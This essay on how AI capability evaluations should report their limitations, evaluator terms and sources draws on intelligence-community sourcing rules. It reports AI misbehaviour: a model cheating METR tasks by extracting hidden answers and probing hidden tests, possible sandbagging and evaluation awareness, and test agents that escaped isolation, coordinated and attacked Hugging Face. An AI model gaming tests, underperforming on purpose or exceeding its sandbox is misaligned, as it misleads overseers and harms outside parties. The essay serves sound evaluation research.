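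The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited, though it is easy to misquote as the error rate of the whole test. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. OpenAI considers the faulty problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. If they were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

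An audit of only the problems that a model fails is also biased. It will mostly find tests that are too strict, because tests that are too lenient let wrong answers pass. To learn whether the faults raise or lower the score overall, an evaluator has to check some of the passes too.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

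This time, some tests rejected good solutions, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers named the second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%, so even its rough frequency is uncertain.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least 10.3 percentage points of the best score must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be legitimate, because a model can guess what a vague task requires. But the score doesn't measure the share of real software tasks that the model can do.

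### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination usually pushes scores up. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. If memorization explains all 31 successes, contamination added about six points to the score.

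To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some problems. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores.

SWE-bench Verified therefore has one fault that lowers scores and another that raises them. These faults do not necessarily cancel out. They also interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that is unfair to models that have not.

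A more direct way to estimate the effect is to compare scores on questions that a developer has seen with scores on questions held back from it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, can do this with FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, because OpenAI has access to only part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 42% of the held-back problems, which is the pattern contamination would produce. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the held-back problems. Neither difference was statistically significant.

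Even a 30-point gap was weak evidence, because the hardest tier had only 48 problems. A report that says "we found no significant evidence of contamination" should therefore also state the smallest effect the check could have detected.

### Weak elicitation and deliberate failure

Weak elicitation lowers scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one simple way to spot it. After each evaluation, staff check whether the model's token budget (the amount of text it could read and write) was large enough. If many runs ended because the budget ran out, the result is a lower bound, and the report should say so.

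A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters less for tests of ability than for tests of behaviour, since a model that tries its best will get much the same score whether or not it suspects a test. But a model could underperform on purpose, for example because a high score might lead its developer to restrict it. The score would then be too low, and more effort on prompts might not raise it.

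When testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the model's raw reasoning, where it observed substantial awareness of the situation and reasoning about the test environment. METR didn't claim that the model had held back. It was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was easy to see, and it credited OpenAI for not training the model to make its reasoning look better. But it warned that if a future model shows much less of this behaviour, that model may have learned to hide it.

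A report should state whether the evaluator could read the model's reasoning, how often the reasoning mentioned a test, and whether scores differed when it did. Odd patterns, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones, are also worth reporting. None of these checks can rule out deliberate failure, and nobody can reliably estimate its extent from the score alone.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

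Cheating creates a different problem, because the evaluator must decide how to score it. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what was in the hidden tests.

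METR published the time horizon under each way of scoring these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The interval around 11.3 hours has an upper limit of 40 hours, well below the other two figures, because it covers only sampling error under one scoring rule. A reader who saw only the first row would not know how much the choice of rule matters.

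Each rule has something in its favor, but none is satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model does the work it was given. But a model that stole an answer might also have been able to work it out, so the result may be too low. Leaving the attempts out avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although the skill needed to break a test is also worrying.

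METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A report on a test where cheating is possible should therefore include the instructions on what was allowed, the number of attempts flagged and the score under each rule.

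### Correcting a published result

Some errors come to light only after publication. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the statistical model behind all its time horizons. The model fits a curve for each AI system:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had been penalising large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. For the strongest systems, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were too long.

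METR explained on 20 March that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine reported Claude Opus 4.6's original horizon as about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. The correction reduced it to 11 hours 59 minutes. This is well inside the old interval, so readers who had taken the interval seriously had little to revise. Many probably hadn't, since METR (2026) had published a warning in January from one of the method's main authors that many readers overstate its precision.

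METR's public update log gives the date of the correction and one line about a mistake that affected the measurements. It omits the direction and size of the effect, which readers had to find in the longer post 17 days later. A correction notice should include both, along with the affected results and whether any conclusion changes.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid but had no corrected scores yet. It was right to publish the warning early, because people were still citing the old scores.

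The corrected version came out a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final error rate as 42%. The changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, and it links to the old version, so readers can work out which version an old score came from.

The effect on scores was large. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on the hardest tier, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. The post takes its before and after figures from different sources, so the exact gain is uncertain. If the pattern is right, most of the errors had marked correct answers wrong. In that case, the old scores were still usable for comparing models but far too low as measures of what any one model could do. For a dangerous ability, an error in a model's own score is worse than an error in the ranking,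 because the developer compares that score with a fixed threshold.

### How to word a limitation

A statement of a test's limitations is useful if it gives the likely direction of the error and its rough size. Many reports contain a sentence such as "these results may not fully reflect the model's capabilities", which doesn't help the reader because it is true of every test.

METR's post of 20 March is a good model. It has a table that lists the main sources of uncertainty in its time horizons and estimates the size of most of them. The choice of tasks often changes the horizons by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the estimated length of tasks might make the strongest models' horizons about 30% too long, but METR can't exclude anything from 0% to 60%. That last estimate is very rough but still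 much more useful than a general warning. The uncertainty arises because METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

A similar table for the laboratory test might look like this, again with invented details:

| Source of error | Likely direction | Rough size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of questions | Either | The 95% interval is 71 to 91, allowing for the groups. |
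| Automatic grader | Score too low | About 3 points. The corrected score is 86, with an interval of 71 to 95. |
| Marking guide | Score too low | Up to 2 points. We reread all 17 failed answers and 20 passed ones. The guide had rejected two workable answers and accepted no bad ones. |
| No web search | Score too low | Not measured. It can't be more than 17 points, because the score can't exceed 100. |
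| Contamination | Score too high | Probably small. We have never put the questions online, but textbooks cover all 25 procedures. |
| Deliberate failure | Score too low | Unknown. The model's reasoning mentioned a test on nine questions, and it got eight of them right. |

The evaluator shouldn't simply add these up, because some overlap. For instance, the grader check and the rereading of failed answers may have caught the same mistakes.

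The report should also state whether any of the errors could change the conclusion. The model scored 83, so the evaluator already accepts that it may have the ability, and errors that make the score too low don't matter much. Contamination would have to account for at least 24 of the correct answers to bring the score below the threshold of 60, which is implausible for private questions. If the model had scored 55, the errors in the same table could change the conclusion, because the lack of web search could easily explain the five-point shortfall.

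## Saying who ran the test and on what terms

Suppose the model had scored 55 on the laboratory test, below the rule-out threshold, so that the developer could release it with lighter safeguards. Readers would have more reason to doubt that score if the developer ran the test than if an outsider did. They would have less reason to doubt a developer's score of 83, because it would make release harder. On a coding test, the developer has the opposite incentive, because a high score helps sell the model.

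A paid contractor probably wants another contract, even though it has no model to launch. It may also sell other things to the companies whose models it tests. In February 2025, the US government's testing institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company to evaluate models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, Scale mainly provides training data for AI, so the developers whose models it tests are also potential customers.

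A non-profit may take no fees and still need something from the developer. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. Conversely, a non-profit whose staff and donors worry about AI risk may be quicker to read an ambiguous result as dangerous.

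Although a government institute doesn't need the developer's money, it may need the developer's permission to test a model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Governments also have their own interests, especially if they control who tests a model first.

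A report should describe the terms of the test as well as name the evaluator, because an independent score isn't necessarily more accurate than the developer's. A developer knows its model well and can spend months on elicitation, whereas an outsider may get a few days. A score of 55 from an independent evaluator after four days could be weaker evidence than a 55 from the developer after two months.

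### The terms a report should disclose

A report should state:

- who designed the test, who ran it, who graded the answers and who wrote the report
- who paid, and what other business, shareholdings or close personal ties connect the evaluator with the developer
- what access the evaluator had to the model and to information about it, and for how many working days
- whether the developer could review, edit, cut or block the report before publication
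- what the evaluator asked for and did not get

The first item needs four answers because different organisations often do the four jobs. For example, OpenAI tested o3 on its own version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark that others had designed. The last item is the easiest to leave out, and readers cannot work it out themselves. If an evaluator did not fine-tune the model, readers need to know whether it never asked to, which is a choice about method, or asked and was refused, which is information about the developer.

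In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard format for reporting this context. An audit card covers the evaluator's identity, the evaluation's scope and method, the access and resources available, safeguards on the integrity of the process, and arrangements for review. Most of the existing evaluation reports the team examined omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level of access.

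An audit card describes whatever terms the evaluator got. AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, also sets minimum conditions. An evaluator must have enough technical access to assess the characteristics it is testing. Where relevant, it should also get the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training, the developer's own test results and a list of known weaknesses. The standard includes a list of questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted the standard voluntarily.

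SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, answered those questions after evaluating OpenAI's Astra model. NPR reports that OpenAI had agreed to five business days but SecureBio got four. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio also reduced the scope of its work. Although the standard did not get SecureBio more time, it did get the figure published, so readers can treat any reassuring result from those four days with caution.

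### Levels of access

The European Union's code of practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't spell out what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
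| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 (black-box) | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including with safety filters off and on versions without safety training | System prompt, hazardous topics in the training data, the developer's statements about its own results, how the safety filters work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data, and see the probabilities it gives to each possible next piece of text | Tool settings and detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
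| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change the model's internal states | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The paper matches these levels to the code's three standards: "best practice" (confusingly, the lowest), "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The match is the team's own reading of a code it admits is open to interpretation, and the team knew only what companies had made public about access. The paper considers AL1 the minimum under the code and AL2 clearly within reach for developers today.

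With black-box access, the result depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator tries. The evaluator can't try everything a user might type, and black-box testing is unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a better estimate of the most the model can do. Output probabilities show how likely the model was to give each answer, so the evaluator needs fewer runs to get a precise score.

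White-box methods, which examine a model's internals, have found harmful behaviour in open models that question-and-answer testing missed. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need white-box access because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. When the paper came out, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model.

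### What a hurried test can show

In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing benchmarks, try basic prompts and find obvious weaknesses, but according to Charnock and colleagues, they usually can't design a new test, build a suitable harness or repeat runs that failed. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

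Rushed testing weakens a reassuring result much more than a worrying one. If a model designs a working cyberattack on the second day, the model can do it, although a single success may be luck and the evaluator needs more runs to measure how often it succeeds. If the model produces no working attack in four days, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt.

Giving evaluators more time can also make their results less accurate. A developer may keep training the model during a 20-day test, so the version tested may differ from the one the public gets.

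The paper is slightly inconsistent about time. It attributes AL1's weak assurance partly to "minimal time", yet its table gives AL1 at least 20 business days. A report that claims "AL1 access" should therefore also state the number of days. The levels also don't cover whether the evaluator could interview employees or publish freely, which have since become two of the most disputed terms.

### The late disclosure about FrontierMath

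In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, up from about 2% for the best earlier models. Epoch AI had introduced the benchmark the month before without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it, and acknowledged the funding in its paper only on the day of the o3 announcement.

The acknowledgement didn't mention OpenAI's access to the problems. In January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong complained that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open about it. He also said that OpenAI had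 agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set of problems from OpenAI as a check.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI's 25% came from a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed. The people judging the 25% in December would have asked for a score on held-back problems if they had known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and seen most of the answers. One sentence could have told them, but Epoch AI had signed away the right to publish it.

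### What METR discloses about its own terms

In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR stated that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text, and that this was not true of METR's other published reports. Approval is a stronger right than a chance to correct mistakes. Readers can't know what METR would have written without this requirement, though METR did disclose it. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI also assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results.

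METR got better terms for a later project, in which it tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which of their confidential evidence METR published, but METR reports that they had no editorial control. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits after they commented.

The most useful part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is its account of where the process was weak. METR admits that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It contested relatively few redactions and sometimes held back an unflattering claim, and some of the evidence it removed left no trace in the public text. It also offered companies a "silent exit", so a reader can't tell whether a company missing from the report had dropped out. These disclosures make the report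 look less independent than a bare statement of "no editorial control" would have, but they probably describe most work of this kind more accurately.

A review of a developer's risk report should also identify any conclusions that depend on evidence readers can't see. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on confidential evidence. It also states that it did not check whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of the report.

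Outsiders can learn much more when they have a company's internal records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated with Redwood Research, another non-profit, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Outsiders could not have found any of this by questioning the finished model.

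METR's report covers a single incident, in which a victim outside OpenAI had already raised the alarm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposed method for such investigations includes interviewing employees and studying the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. Both depend on the company's cooperation.

### A terms entry for the laboratory test

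The laboratory test needs a short entry on its terms to go with the one on its method. The details are again invented.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Design, running and report | We did all three. We are a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks. |
| Grading | A model from a different developer graded the answers, and two biologists checked a sample. |
| Funding | Two foundations paid for the work, including the human experts. One of them owns shares in a rival of the developer. |
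| Benefits from the developer | Free use of the model, worth about $200. We took no fee. |
| Personal ties | One of our five staff on the project worked for the developer until last year. |
| Access | A version without safety training, its full reasoning and the system prompt. |
| Time | Eight business days. We asked for 20. |
| Review | The developer had the draft for five days and corrected two facts. It could require us to remove dangerous or confidential details but could not block publication. |
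| Requests refused | We asked to fine-tune the model, and the developer refused for security reasons. We also asked for its own biology results and got no reply. |

The eight days and the refused fine-tuning hardly matter for a score of 83, but they would be good reasons not to treat a score of 55 as ruling anything out. The foundation's shares matter slightly more for the 83, because the foundation could gain if a rival's model looked dangerous. The evaluator's best answer to this concern is that it fixed the threshold and the marking guide before testing the model.

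### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could observe a model during training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord, which includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

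Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government sources should eventually provide the money. The two companies also have a joint business that sells Anthropic's products. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers, a condition Accenture does not meet. Its evaluations could still be good, but every report it writes about Anthropic should disclose both the fee and the joint business.

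The terms of two later arrangements are public in some detail. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describe Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI.

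| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
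| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
| Developer's power over the report | No veto, but it can require redactions in narrow categories | It may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
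| Evaluator's answer | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to its promise. Its other partners get less, and those in its lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four pilot assessments covers whether the company follows its safety commitments. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

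The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states an objection that better access would not resolve. A company could truthfully advertise evaluators' access before they had tested anything. Readers told only that six evaluators spent four months inside a company learn what the evaluators could have examined, but not what they did examine, what they found, or whether their method would have caught a problem.

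A 2021 New York City law required outside audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. The White House pledge could also have little effect, since it is voluntary and the companies choose their own auditors.

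But evaluators can't collect some kinds of evidence without access. In October 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. The announcement is evidence because it describes an attempt to break something and the result. Reports from embedded evaluators should be equally specific and list the claims tested, the records examined and the questions left open. A company that cites its embedded evaluators before they have published such a report is asking for credit too early.

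### Why developers limit access

Developers have real security concerns. An evaluator that can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to defeat those filters, and that information would help an attacker if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards. The probabilities exposed by grey-box access can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators also work for several companies, so they might accidentally pass one company's trade secrets to another. Anthropic gives this risk as its reason for withholding model architecture from METR, though Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so.

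Supervising outside testers also takes staff time, and a long test can delay a launch. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, presents outside assessments as a complement to in-house testing, to be used "where appropriate".

Evaluators have practical answers to most of the security concerns. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts over a controlled connection, and log what they do. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, and only a small internal group can see the most restricted. Its team at Anthropic can't share that work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Charnock and colleagues add that a single contact person and common standards would save developers time.

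These measures don't settle the dispute about trade secrets, because a detail that a company wants to protect may also matter for safety. For example, a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. An evaluator would need to know that, but the company would want to keep it from competitors. The company will have to trust the evaluator with some of these details, and the public will have to accept that it won't see all of them.

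Security is a much weaker reason for giving evaluators too little time. An evaluator with four days can leak almost as much as one with 20, so a short deadline mainly keeps the launch on schedule. Security is no reason to hide the terms, because it would not help an attacker or a rival to learn that the evaluator had four days, could not fine-tune the model and had to remove two passages.

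## How intelligence reports describe sources and grade them

Intelligence agencies have been asking readers to trust hidden evidence for much longer than AI developers have. An analyst may want to warn a president using information from an informant whose government would kill him if his name leaked. The agencies therefore use source statements, short descriptions of who produced a piece of evidence, what access and interests they had, and how reliable the evidence is. The American rules for writing these statements are public, and one report's serious errors about its sources strongly influenced them.

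### Curveball and the 2002 estimate

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. It stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, whereas estimates in the late 1990s had concluded only that it could have them. The main reason for the change was a series of reports that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile factories. Nearly all of them came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball.

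A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball, passed the results to the Americans and refused to let them interview him. The Pentagon's human intelligence service then circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. It did not try to check whether he was reliable, because it saw its job as only passing the reports on.

There were plenty of warnings:

- In May 2000, an American official managed to meet Curveball once and found him badly hung over. He also spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had given his lack of English as a reason to refuse a meeting.
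- By early 2001, the foreign service was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him.
- In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that images of one site showed a wall across the route that his mobile factories supposedly took. American analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
- In April 2002, a second foreign service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of what he had told them.

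The estimate's readers learned almost none of this. The estimate attributed its claims about the mobile factories to multiple sources, but the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. The Pentagon had declared one of those three a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his report, so it went into the estimate. The estimate also described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have thought the word meant he was trustworthy.

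After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. They found no mobile factories, and two captured trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. In May 2004, the CIA formally judged that Curveball's reporting was fabricated.

The analysts had known how to describe such a source properly. A December 2000 intelligence report on the same claims cited "credible reporting from a single source" and said the agencies could not confirm it. Less than two years later, the agencies cited several sources instead of one and omitted the caveat.

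### What Directive 206 requires

In 2004, Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to coordinate the intelligence agencies, and required checks on whether their reports described sources and uncertainty properly. The office issued two directives in 2007 and later revised both. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Directive 206, sets rules for sourcing so that readers can judge the quality and range of the evidence, and those with the right clearance can find the original sources.

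The directive has three main devices:

| Device | Subject | Contents | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source reference citation | One source, in a numbered endnote | The organisation or person behind the information, an identifier that leads to the source, the title, date and page, and the secrecy level of the citation, the extracted information and the whole document | Required |
| Source descriptor | The quality of one source | Factors such as accuracy, completeness, age, possible deception, method of collection, and the source's access, motives, bias and expertise | Required in the endnote if it is not in the main text |
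| Source summary statement | All the sources together | Strengths and weaknesses, the sources that matter most to the main judgments, the sources that support or contradict one another, and any specialist expertise used | "Strongly encouraged" |

An analyst must add a citation whenever the text refers directly to a source or a particular judgment depends on one. The citation should lead to the most original source available, because three reports that all repeat one informant look like three pieces of evidence until someone traces them back. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not merely to show how much research they did.

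For intelligence and diplomatic sources, the analyst must take the descriptor from the source document, and must note and explain any substantial change to it. That should make it harder for a doubtful informant to be described as a "credible defector" as his story passes from one report to the next.

The directive did not exist in 2002, but a summary statement for the mobile factories might have looked like this:

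> Our judgment that Iraq has mobile factories depends mainly on one Iraqi engineer, who has supplied about 100 reports. A foreign service interviews him, and only one American official has met him. His technical descriptions are detailed and plausible, but images contradict part of his account, and two foreign services have reported problems with him. Two other sources have supplied one report each. We have discarded a report from a fourth source as a fabrication.

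Someone in the American agencies knew each of these facts before the estimate came out. The paragraph names nobody and would probably have been more useful to a minister or senator than endnotes. Oddly, the summary statement is the only one of the three devices that the directive doesn't require.

The rules differ in some situations. If a report is urgent, analysts may send it without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources within 30 days. If a source is a conversation or a web page that may change, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. Less classified versions, including the short extracts called tearlines, should keep as much sourcing as their classification allows. Public versions omit all sourcing, so their readers cannot make the assessment that the directive is meant to allow.

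The agencies have also had to adapt the rules to newer kinds of material. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes a supplementary standard for publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence. GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* quotes Jason Barrett, the official in charge of open-source work, calling the standard the first of several necessary updates.

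### Nine standards of tradecraft

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Directive 203, covers the analysis itself. It requires every analytic report to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available intelligence. The fifth requirement is to meet nine standards of "tradecraft", the agencies' word for professional technique. An analyst should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods
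2. express and explain the uncertainty in the main judgments
3. separate the underlying intelligence from assumptions and judgments
4. consider alternative explanations
5. show why the analysis matters to its readers and what it implies
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain whether the judgments have changed since earlier reports
8. make accurate judgments
9. use charts, maps and other visual material where they help.

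Directive 206 gives the details of the first standard. The third requires analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. In the Iraq case, one such assumption was that years of searches had failed because the factories were well hidden. An analyst who had to write that down might have noticed that the searches would also have failed if the factories didn't exist.

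The seventh standard would have required an explanation of why "could have" had become "has". The eighth requires accuracy. In practice, this means that analysts must not avoid hard questions to reduce their risk of being wrong, and must be specific enough about likelihood and timing for someone to check the judgment later.

### Likelihood in seven bands

Directive 203 gives analysts two sets of words for probability, each with seven terms:

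| Probability | First set | Second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets, because readers might think that "likely" and "probable" mean different things. An analyst who mixes them must add a note explaining that such terms mean the same thing.

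The bands are narrow at the ends and in the middle, and wide elsewhere. "Likely" covers probabilities from about 55% to 80%. A minister might reasonably gamble at 80% but not at 55%, so the word can hide a difference that affects the decision. The scale also stops at 1% and 99%, so it has no term for certainty.

Even with the bands, writers need to take care that readers understand what they mean. In 1951, an American estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, an early leader of American intelligence analysis, took that to mean odds of about 65 to 35. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

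Official definitions solve only part of this problem. In 2019, a team in Melbourne ran an online experiment in which 924 people read statements containing Directive 203's terms and gave the probability they thought each term meant. Without a guide to the terms, an average of 32% of answers agreed with the official bands. When the text gave the numbers in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", agreement rose to 66%. Letting people click to open the full table, or hover over a term to see its range, made little difference.

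Even with the numbers in front of them, people gave answers outside the range about a third of the time. The result is still a strong argument for putting the numbers in the sentence, because a definition elsewhere helps only the readers who look for it, and most seem not to.

### Confidence, which nobody quite defined

Likelihood is how probable a conclusion is, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be highly confident that it has an even chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each an even chance, but with very little confidence. News of an injured goalkeeper would change the football estimate, but nothing similar would change the coin estimate.

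Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" would break this rule. Readers can't tell whether the analyst thinks an attack is very likely or has good evidence that it is moderately likely. An analyst could instead write, "An attack is likely. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because our best source left the army a year ago."

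The directive lists factors that confidence may depend on, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the subject, but it does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The 2002 estimate had used "high confidence" without a definition, and the reforms did not add one.

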